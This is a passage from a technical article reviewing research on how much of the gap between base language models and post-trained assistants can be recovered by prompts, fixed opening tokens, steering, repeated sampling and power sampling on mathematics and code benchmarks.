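For Qwen3 4B, the plain prompt closes more than half of the gap in both mathematics and code. The chat template removes the advantage that HumanEval's format usually gives base models. On GSM8K, the template may be the main problem. Rank and colleagues say the test uses ten examples even with the template, although their results table labels the base models' row "zero-shot" (no examples).

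Qwen3 4B can probably do better still. LM Market Cap's *Qwen3-4B*, a page on a site that tracks AI models, lists 87.8% on GSM8K and 54.1% on MATH but doesn't specify whether the scores belong to the base model or the assistant. They very likely belong to the base model, because the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the assistant 97.0% on MATH-500. If so, the recovered share on GSM8K rises from 63% to about 88%. This figure is rough because the scores come from different test set-ups.

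Gemma 3 4B did equally badly with both prompts, but this is weak evidence that it can't do arithmetic. In *ANDES*, an agent fine-tuned it for up to ten hours on one graphics processor, using data generated by GPT-4o, and its GSM8K score rose to 76.6%. The data may have taught it some mathematics, but a rise of 70 points from so little training suggests that neither prompt brought out most of what the model could do.

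Rank and colleagues also found that, with the template, the base models averaged 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where random guessing gives 25%. Lack of knowledge can't explain a score so far below chance, so most of the lost marks must come from replies that the grader couldn't use. The plain prompt raised the average to 22.6%.

### Examples in the prompt compared with instruction tuning

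If examples can recover so much of the gap, instruction tuning may have much the same effect as a good prompt. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this idea by fine-tuning 90 models from the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The training data covered 37 tasks, rewritten as instructions with answers. Tuning the models themselves gave them a cleaner comparison than using a commercial assistant, whose developer may not disclose its training data.

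They compared five set-ups:

- The base model gets only the question.
- The base model also gets correct examples from the task's training set.
- An ordinary instruction-tuned model gets only the question.
- A model tuned to write its own examples before answering gets only the question.
- The base model gets the examples that this second tuned model wrote.

The last set-up helps separate tuning's possible effect on working out what an instruction asks for from its possible effect on carrying out the task. If a base model does well with the machine-written examples, it was already able to carry out the task and mainly needed to know what the task was.

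The Llama 2 13B base model performed close to random guessing when given only the question. With examples in the prompt, its performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of the tuned models. This correlation held across model sizes and families, and also depended on which tasks were in the tuning data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what a tuned model can do, just as it limits the base model.

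A correlation between base model and assistant scores does not measure the size of the gap between them. If a base model scored 20, 40 and 60 on three tasks and its assistant scored 50, 70 and 90, the correlation would be perfect, but the assistant would lead by 30 points on each task. Some tasks are harder for almost any model, which would produce a correlation by itself. Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoid comparing the scores directly because a tuned model has seen far more examples than a prompt contains.

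The study uses only supervised fine-tuning, and its tests mostly cover language understanding and generation. It therefore supports the latent-capability reading for ordinary instruction tuning, but it is much weaker evidence about assistants trained with reinforcement learning on thousands of mathematics problems.

### Whether a wrong answer is a failed attempt

All of these comparisons count a base model's wrong answer as a failure. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a mistake because training rewards a base model for predicting likely text, whether or not the text is correct. They compare such scoring to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell a patient's sex from a scan. If the classifier did worse with older patients, researchers couldn't conclude that such classifiers are biased at predicting sex, because nobody had trained this one to do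 it.

Good training text mostly contains correct answers, but Chan and colleagues argue that good textbooks also include wrong ones on purpose. They found examples in the training data of an Olmo model, including a demonstration of a common mistake about supply and demand. After "Answer:", a base model might therefore write a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. A grader would mark this as an error, even though it would be a reasonable continuation of a textbook.

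They also argue that correct conclusions can be a by-product of simple patterns in text. Earlier research found a mechanism in a language model that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". It finds the names, suppresses the repeated one and outputs the other. A similar rule could complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C without checking the logic. That conclusion is valid, but the rule would also give C after "All A are B. All C are B", where it is invalid.

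According to Chan and colleagues, post-training changes the task a model is trained to do. In instruction data, the text after the assistant marker is always meant to be a successful response, so it is fair to judge an assistant on correctness. The score gap between a base model and an assistant may therefore partly reflect the two models doing different tasks, rather than the assistant doing the same task better.

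The argument is persuasive about wrong answers under a bare prompt, but it is weaker when the prompt makes a correct answer the likely continuation, as a series of correctly solved problems does. The tumour analogy is also imperfect, because developers train base models on a huge amount of worked mathematics. To predict the next number in a correct calculation reliably, a model has to do something equivalent to the calculation, even if correctness was never an explicit training goal. A simple rule about repeated words is unlikely to solve most of GSM8K.

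Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, tested base models with a prompt that gives several worked examples, each labelled "Problem:" and "Solution:", and stops the model when it starts to write another problem. They compared this with a typical assistant prompt, which tells the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. On CMath, a set of Chinese elementary-school problems, switching from the assistant prompt to the worked examples raised the Llama 3.1 70B base model's score from 17.7% to 76.1% and Gemma 2 27B's from 3.6% to 75.9%.

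Both the examples and the labels in a prompt affect scores. Adding examples to the assistant prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B to 67.8% on CMath but lowered it from 11.6% to 2.8% on another Chinese mathematics test. With the labels and no examples, it scored 45.3% on CMath and 47.6% on the other test. Qwen2.5 72B depended much less on the prompt, plausibly because its base training already included text in the style of instructions and answers. The new prompt raised its CMath score from 74.3% to 83.1% but lowered its scores on some harder tests.

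Luan and colleagues also checked whether the grader was missing correct answers. They had a language model judge the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 20.6% on CMath with the assistant prompt. The judge raised the score to only 22.7%, while the new prompt raised it to about 53% with the original grader. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes in the model's replies rather than in how they were graded. The grader mattered more on CollegeMath, a harder test, where the judge raised the assistant-prompt score from 2.9% to 9.9%. The new prompt scored 24.4% with the same judge.

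Scores under the new prompt also predict the assistants' results better. Six Llama base models form 15 pairs. On CMath, 11 of these pairs ranked in the same order as the corresponding assistants under the old prompt, and 14 did under the new one. Such close agreement would be surprising if the base models' correct answers were coincidences. The improvement was much weaker on 16 checkpoints that Luan and colleagues had pretrained themselves.

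If Chan and colleagues are right, subtracting a base model's score from the assistant's doesn't measure what post-training added. Under the reply to their objection, the comparison is still useful, but only when the base model is given the best prompt anyone has found. The assistant's remaining lead is then an upper limit on the capability that post-training added, as long as the assistant's own prompt isn't lowering its score. For Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, that limit is 52 points with the chat template and 19 with the plain prompt. It falls to about 6 if the 87.8% score belongs to the base model.

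## Two fixed opening tokens that close most of the gap

Worked examples help a base model by making a solution the likely continuation, but a much smaller change to the text can do the same. In prefilling, a researcher writes the first few tokens of the model's answer, and the model continues with its weights unchanged. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that prefilling two well-chosen tokens raised Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised the same base model's accuracy to 75%.

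Prefilling separates two things that an ordinary score mixes together. If x is the prompt, c the opening of the answer and y the rest, then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

The first factor is the chance that the model begins its answer with c, and the second is the chance that it then continues with y. A model may score badly because it rarely begins well, even if it continues well when it does, as was the case for Olmo 3 7B. Without help, it was right 72% of the time when its answer began with a period and a blank line, but 25% of the time when a single line break followed the period. Easier problems don't explain the difference, because on the 340 problems where both blank-line and other openings occurred, answers with blank-line openings were correct 47 percentage points more often.

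### Choosing an opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues began with beam search, which builds up likely sequences one token at a time. It gave them the 20 openings, each at most two tokens long, that the base model was most likely to write itself on 30 MATH training problems. For each opening, they sampled 16 answers per problem and measured how well the final answers agreed, using entropy:

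H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the samples that end in answer a. The entropy is 0 bits if all 16 samples agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. The researchers kept the opening with the lowest average entropy, on the reasoning that guesses scatter while worked solutions tend to agree.

Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong, but it worked well here. Of the 500 openings tried on Olmo 3 7B, the one chosen by agreement ranked eighth, 1.1 points below the best.

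For Olmo 3 7B, the opening is a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". The prompt's last sentence has no period, so the model tends to supply one. For Qwen3 14B, the opening is "Alright" followed by a comma. Each model's opening is the same for every problem, and picking it from 20 candidates takes fewer than five bits of information. That is far too little to teach the model any mathematics, so prefilling only elicits ability it already has.

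The opening does not need particular words to work. On Olmo 3 7B, the period and blank line alone scored 76.6%, and "Okay" alone scored 74.9%. But a period and a single line break scored only 26.2%, and ten randomly drawn openings scored between 27% and 47%. Wang and colleagues also ran an automatic prompt optimizer that, unlike their own search, had access to the correct answers. It produced an explicit suggestion to analyse the problem carefully, which scored 67.0%.

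### Scores in mathematics and code

The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. AMC 23 is a set of 40 problems from a high-school contest easier than AIME, and OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad problems.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B base | With fixed opening | After reinforcement learning | Recovered share | Qwen3 14B base | With fixed opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
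| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 265% | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 81% | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 70% | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 60% | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49% | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

On MATH-500, Olmo's recovered share is

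(77.9 − 42.2) ÷ (75.0 − 42.2) ≈ 109%.

The comparison is fair to the trained model, because the same opening raised its score only to 75.3%. The GSM8K share of 265% means little, because the trained model's low score on grade-school problems, like that of Kimi K2's assistant, probably reflects the test set-up rather than its ability.

The two tokens close only about half of Olmo's gap on AIME 2024, while Qwen3 14B matches or nearly matches its trained version on every mathematics test. This may be because Qwen's trained version had a more modest training run, which would be easier to match. Wang and colleagues trained it themselves on MATH's 7,500 training problems, whereas Olmo is compared with a model that AI2 trained and released.

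The Olmo opening, chosen on mathematics problems alone, also improved coding. It raised the model's HumanEval score from 50.2% to 69.8%, compared with 68.5% after reinforcement learning, so it recovered 107% of the gap. The Qwen3 14B opening lowered HumanEval from 86.3% to 82.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 88.7%. With a different prompt and opening, Qwen3 14B gained about four points. It already wrote good code without an opening, so it had less to recover.

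The search can also miss a good opening. For SmolLM3 3B, it chose a blank line and "The", which raised the HumanEval score from 17.2% to 21.8%. "Okay" would have raised it to 45.8%.

### Whether longer answers explain the gain

The fixed opening lengthened Olmo 3 7B's answers on MATH-500 from an average of about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the extra working might account for the higher score. Some working is clearly necessary, as in a problem where 834 students, two thirds of a school, take music and the task is to find the school's size. The model wrote 1002 and stopped when its answer began with "Answer", but when it began with "Okay", the model wrote 335 tokens of reasoning and reached the correct answer, 1251.

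But length alone doesn't produce the gain. Some openings led to answers about twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored below the unaided model. Beginning with "To" cut the median length from 740 tokens to 368 and raised accuracy from 41.5% to 56.7%.

Wang and colleagues also cut every answer off at the same length and gave credit only if the final answer appeared before the cut. The fixed opening did better at every limit of 1,000 tokens or more, and it reached the trained model's accuracy with about half as many tokens. The unaided model needed a vote among nine answers, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single answer with the fixed opening.

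### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning could raise accuracy by making good openings more common or by improving what comes after them. To find out which, Wang and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The difference was largest at the first two positions and small after that. Training raised the probability of the chosen opening from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen3 14B.

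A small average difference doesn't rule out a few decisive tokens, so a second experiment is more convincing. One Olmo model wrote the start of each answer, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other model finished it. On MATH-500, the base model scored 77.7% when it continued the trained model's openings, slightly more than the trained model scored alone. The trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, close to the base model's own 41.7%, so nearly all the benefit of training was in how the answer began.

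If so, a model that already has a good opening should gain little from training. With the opening fixed and no training, Olmo 3 7B was about as accurate as after 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, and Qwen3 14B about as accurate as after 50. Training them with the opening fixed for up to 300 steps added little. Qwen3 4B was a partial exception, since it needed 100 steps with the opening fixed to match its accuracy after 300 ordinary steps.

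The researchers could replace the training with a small edit to a single weight matrix in the base model's last layer, which made the model nearly always write the opening by itself. Accuracy rose to about the same level as with prefilling, and the model's predictions on ordinary web text hardly changed.

The habit a model learns in training can be tied to one prompt. After reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training but 54.3% with another standard prompt. Fixing the opening tokens of its answers under the second prompt raised its score to 92.4%. The base model's score under the second prompt rose from 46.0% to 91.5% when its answers began with a blank line.

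Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence using a different method. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, they froze a base model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train a few small vectors added to its internal activations. These vectors produced much of the gain from full training. The last-layer vector acted mainly on the first token of the answer, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

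### How "chicken" became a reasoning cue

"Okay" contains no instruction to reason, so its effect must come from what the model has learned to generate after it. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions generated by other models, and 83% of these traces begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues tested whether this association causes the effect by editing the data and repeating part of the training.

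They took Olmo 3 7B after pretraining and trained it on three versions of a 10-billion-token mid-training set, a tenth of the usual amount. The first version was the original text. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the third, they made the same replacement, but also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The three runs were otherwise identical. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy, with each opening word placed after a blank line.

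| Opening word | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | Renamed, with "Okay" moved to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

Training on the renamed data raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 2.4% to 37.2%. When asked to factor an expression, the model trained on the original data continued "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the renamed data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. The second model still treated a chicken as a bird in ordinary sentences.

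The edit shows that a word can acquire its effect from the text that follows it in training, regardless of its meaning. It doesn't show that the reasoning traces gave the model its mathematical ability, because all three versions contained the same traces. The 35-point rise overstates the benefit of the new cue. "Chicken" originally scored far below the baseline with no fixed opening because it led the model off the subject, and that baseline rose after the edit. In the renamed version, "Chicken" scores about 14 points above the baseline, compared with 18 for "Okay" in the original.

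"Okay" kept its effect even after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, probably because it already helped before mid-training. At the end of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B and 32B both scored higher with the fixed opening than without it, and mid-training widened the advantage. The effect of "Hmm" also seems to predate mid-training. It opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay", perhaps because ordinary text also uses it before someone thinks aloud. Further training can still overwrite the association. When "Okay" introduced questions in the training data, the model responded to it by writing new questions, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

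These results also hold at full scale and in another model. After 100 billion tokens of mid-training, "Chicken" scored 76.9% in the renamed version and 18.2% in the original. In SmolLM3 3B, where the traces made up only 0.55% of the training tokens, the same edit raised the score from 1.1% to 11.7%.

Prompt instructions can work in a similar way. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the score with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, slightly above the 14.9% for "Think step by step". Both scores are low, so this is weaker evidence than the chicken experiment.

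### Where a fixed opening falls short

Fixed openings still help when the prompt already contains worked examples, but not in every model. With four solved problems in the prompt, they raised MATH-500 scores by 16 points for Qwen3 4B, 29 for Olmo 3 7B, 31 for Qwen3 14B and 43 for Olmo 3 32B. SmolLM3 3B barely changed, going from 38.0% to 38.2%, although its opening had added 31 points when the prompt had no examples. The examples may already have provided the same benefit as the opening, but SmolLM3 scored highest, 50.6%, with the opening and no examples.

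Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama 3.1 8B. Under the prompt without examples, 94% of its replies had no answer the grader could extract, and no opening raised its score above 2%. Worked examples raised the score to 18.7%, and every opening they then added lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, already wrote out solutions unaided and gained at most three points from an opening. A fixed opening can only elicit a way of answering that the base model's training data associates with that opening.

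The comparison model matters as well. Wang and colleagues mostly measured their gains against models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. A full assistant recipe has more stages and produces higher scores. AI2's Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 92.1% on MATH-500, or 93.7% when its reply also began with the fixed opening. Measured against that higher score, the recovered share falls from 109% to

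(77.9 − 42.2) ÷ (93.7 − 42.2) ≈ 69%.

Olmo 3 7B Think, the version tuned to reason at length, scored 96.5% on MATH-500, so the two tokens close 66% of the gap to it. For Qwen3 14B, whose full assistant scored 96.8% in its reasoning mode, they close 59%. The full assistants still score 10 to 19 points higher than the base models given the two tokens.

### Help at later points in the answer

A fixed opening doesn't seem to be enough for harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3 4B on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Beginning every answer with "Alright" raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

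They then ran both models side by side and used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model wrote everything else. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. When the researchers kept "Alright" but used the base model's first choice at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports similar results from replacing 1% to 10% of tokens. It also reports that putting a similar share of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

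This fits the finding that the two models differ little on average after the opening, since a few tokens can redirect a long solution. But 4% of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, and a model chose each one based on the problem and the work so far. A fixed opening provides no such guidance. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of the steps of a good approach, but it is much weaker evidence that the base model could find that approach by itself.

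Steering gives the base model this kind of help without inserting any text. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to make some behaviour more likely. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used such vectors to make base models reason like "thinking" models, which are assistants tuned to write long chains of thought.

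They sorted sentences from the thinking models' reasoning by type of step, such as restating the problem or doing a calculation. They trained one vector for each type, plus a general vector for the overall style of the reasoning. As the base model wrote its answer, the thinking model processed the same text, and its activations determined which vector to add and when.

On MATH-500, steering at only 12% of tokens raised Qwen2.5 32B from 63.4% to 84.4%, which closed 91% of the gap to the thinking model QwQ 32B, at 86.4%. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%, which closed 3.5% of the gap to its thinking counterpart, at 79.8%. In a later version of the study, with nine pairs of models, steering closed about 76% of the gap for thinking models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. The difference may mean that fine-tuning on a stronger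 model's solutions adds more new ability than reinforcement learning does, though steering might also work less well in the fine-tuned pairs.

Control experiments by Venhoff and colleagues suggest that most of the gain came from a general push towards reasoning, much like the effect of "Okay". Qwen2.5 32B scored 76.8% with the general vector alone and no choice of step, which recovers 58% of the gap. It scored 77.8% with the general vector and randomly chosen kinds of step. Choosing the kinds of step correctly added only about seven more points. Timing therefore seems to be the smaller part, although the paper concludes that thinking models mainly learn when to use skills the base model already has.

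The method also depends heavily on the tuned model. The vectors come from training on its solutions, and its activations determine when to steer and toward which kind of step. In the original version, the researchers also tried several steering strengths at each point and kept the token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. Although 15 vectors can't hold the answers to hundreds of problems, as the researchers argue, a 1,000-token solution with steering at 12% of tokens involves about 120 interventions, all guided by a model that can usually solve the problem. The 91% is therefore a less clean measure of the share of the gap recovered than the figures for a fixed opening.

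A base model may still have a skill that steering or a prompt fails to bring out. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector, computed from a base model's own activations, that made the tuned reasoning model backtrack, or stop to reconsider an earlier step. Neither this vector nor one from the reasoning model made the base model backtrack. Fixed opening text did work in at least one other base model, Olmo 3 7B, though that model had seen reasoning traces in mid-training. When its answers began with a fixed "Okay", almost all of them contained a phrase such as "wait" or "hmm", compared with about half of its unaided answers.

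## What repeated sampling shows about reinforcement learning

A fixed opening improves a base model's single try at each problem. Researchers can also give the model hundreds of tries without that opening and count a problem as solved if any try succeeds. If the trained version solves problems that the base model never does, training may have added an ability. Otherwise, training made success more reliable without expanding the set of problems the model can solve.

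The test is most informative about reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards only attempts that the model produced itself.

### How small chances add up

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A problem that seems out of reach on a single try can therefore be one the model is very likely to solve within a few hundred.

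Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. Putting c/n into the first formula would give 44%, and that shortcut is too low on average. When k equals n, each problem simply scores 0 or 1, which makes the far end of a pass@k curve noisy.

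A benchmark score averages over problems, so a model that leads with one try per problem can fall behind with many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any try, while the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. With one try per problem, the trained model leads by 50% to 5%. The base model overtakes it at 14 tries and almost certainly solves both problems within 256.

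### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH problems, with no supervised fine-tuning first. Each model had up to 128 tries per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Both models in each pair had the same prompt and sampling settings, unlike those in Munjal and colleagues' pass@20 comparison.

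The trained models led on every mathematics test when given few tries, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed a similar pattern in their DeepSeekMath model in 2024, but Yue and colleagues point out that they noticed it only with one instruction-tuned starting model and on two tests.

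To see how the pattern develops, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on another 821. Each table cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Model | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
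| After 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 on the held-out problems but hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but this conclusion fits long training better than short training. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, and three did on the held-out problems. No trained model differed from the base model by more than about two points on either test, so the trained and base models seem able to solve roughly the same share of problems within 256 attempts.

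*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely, where training can make the model favor other answers and stop producing the correct ones. The lower variety of the trained model's output doesn't seem to fully explain the losses. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

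Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, sampling 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from two Qwen3 base models and their trained versions. The base models overtook the trained versions, but they needed more samples to do so than older base models had.

| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 128 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
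| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 8B base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter base and trained models differ by less than one problem solved within 256 tries. But the number of problems a trained model solves alone can understate what it learned. When the trained model's tokens were swapped in at points where the two models disagreed, the base model solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, 6 points more than the trained model alone. The gain over the base model alone was almost as large, but it could be due to chance.

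### Sharper sampling instead of training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's better answers more frequent, a different way of sampling might achieve the same thing without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which draws each whole answer with a probability proportional to

p(answer)^α,

where p is the base model's own probability and α is 4. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely answers much more likely relative to the rest.

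A low temperature also favours likely text, but it adjusts each token's probability without accounting for what follows. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of starting with a method that always leads to the same correct solution, and a 60% chance of starting with one that splits evenly among three wrong solutions. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probability of starting with each method, giving weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so it picks the good method 31% of the time. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer, giving weights of 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so it picks the good method 57% of the time.

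Computing these probabilities exactly would mean adding up every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block, and it never checks whether an answer is correct.

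| Base model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers about 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 86% for Qwen2.5 7B. Lowering the temperature alone recovers 67% and 54%, respectively. Power sampling beats the trained models on HumanEval, but their reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so there was no particular reason to expect them to improve at code. The two base models also have identical scores on HumanEval and on the science test GPQA, which may be a copying error.

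With many tries on MATH-500, the method also solved as many problems as ordinary sampling from the base model, while the trained model levelled off at a lower number. A model can therefore give better single answers without losing its variety. The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

The gains were much smaller when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points and recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Karan and Du compare power sampling with sampling at the model's unadjusted probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues compare it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already captures some of the benefit.

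On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. With power sampling, Qwen3 8B scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems, compared with 20.0% both with ordinary sampling and when always choosing the most likely token. The algorithm seems to work less well on long answers, since the share of AIME replies with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. So the base model's most probable answers are often right on moderately difficult problems, but its probabilities are a poor guide to correctness on harder ones.

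### Lucky guesses and programs that pass tests

A model can give the right final number without solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. With 256 guesses per problem, a program would get at least one correct answer on about 23% of problems. With 1,024 guesses, it would do so on about 64%, or 19 of the 30 problems in a year's papers. Real models don't guess evenly across all thousand numbers, but a model that tries many different answers still has many chances to get one right by luck. This probably helps base models more than trained ones. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME runs, the Qwen3 4B base model averaged 9.4 different answers in 16 tries, compared with 8.0 for its trained version.

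Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any working. Of the hard problems left, the base model had a valid solution for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The curves on the filtered set also followed the earlier pattern. These results are reassuring about the method, but six problems are too few to establish how many of the AIME successes came from valid reasoning.

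Other checks of models' reasoning have produced conflicting results. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that the base model Qwen2.5 32B often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Its researchers had another language model check each solution and counted a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. Under this stricter rule, the trained model kept its high scores, but many of the base model's successes no longer counted. The checking model can make mistakes, though, and might favour solutions laid out the way tuned models write them. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), by contrast, reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a random sample that its researchers read themselves.

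Code gives stricter evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing pattern on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are versions of the two Python tests, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of 279 recent programming problems. In one range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, an overlap too large for guessing to plausibly explain.

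Neither starting model in the code experiments was a base model. One was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, and the other was a 14-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning enabled these two models to solve few problems they couldn't already solve with repeated sampling. They don't show that a base model could have written the same programs, since the earlier fine-tuning may have taught the two models how to write them.

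### A higher ceiling on harder problems

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that what repeated sampling shows about reinforcement learning depends on how hard the problems are. They used 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 60 from AIME 2025 and 2026, and gave each model 224 tries per problem. Of those tries, 48 used the original wording, 48 used paraphrases, 48 used versions with different numbers, and 80 used translations into five languages. A problem counted as solved if any try succeeded.

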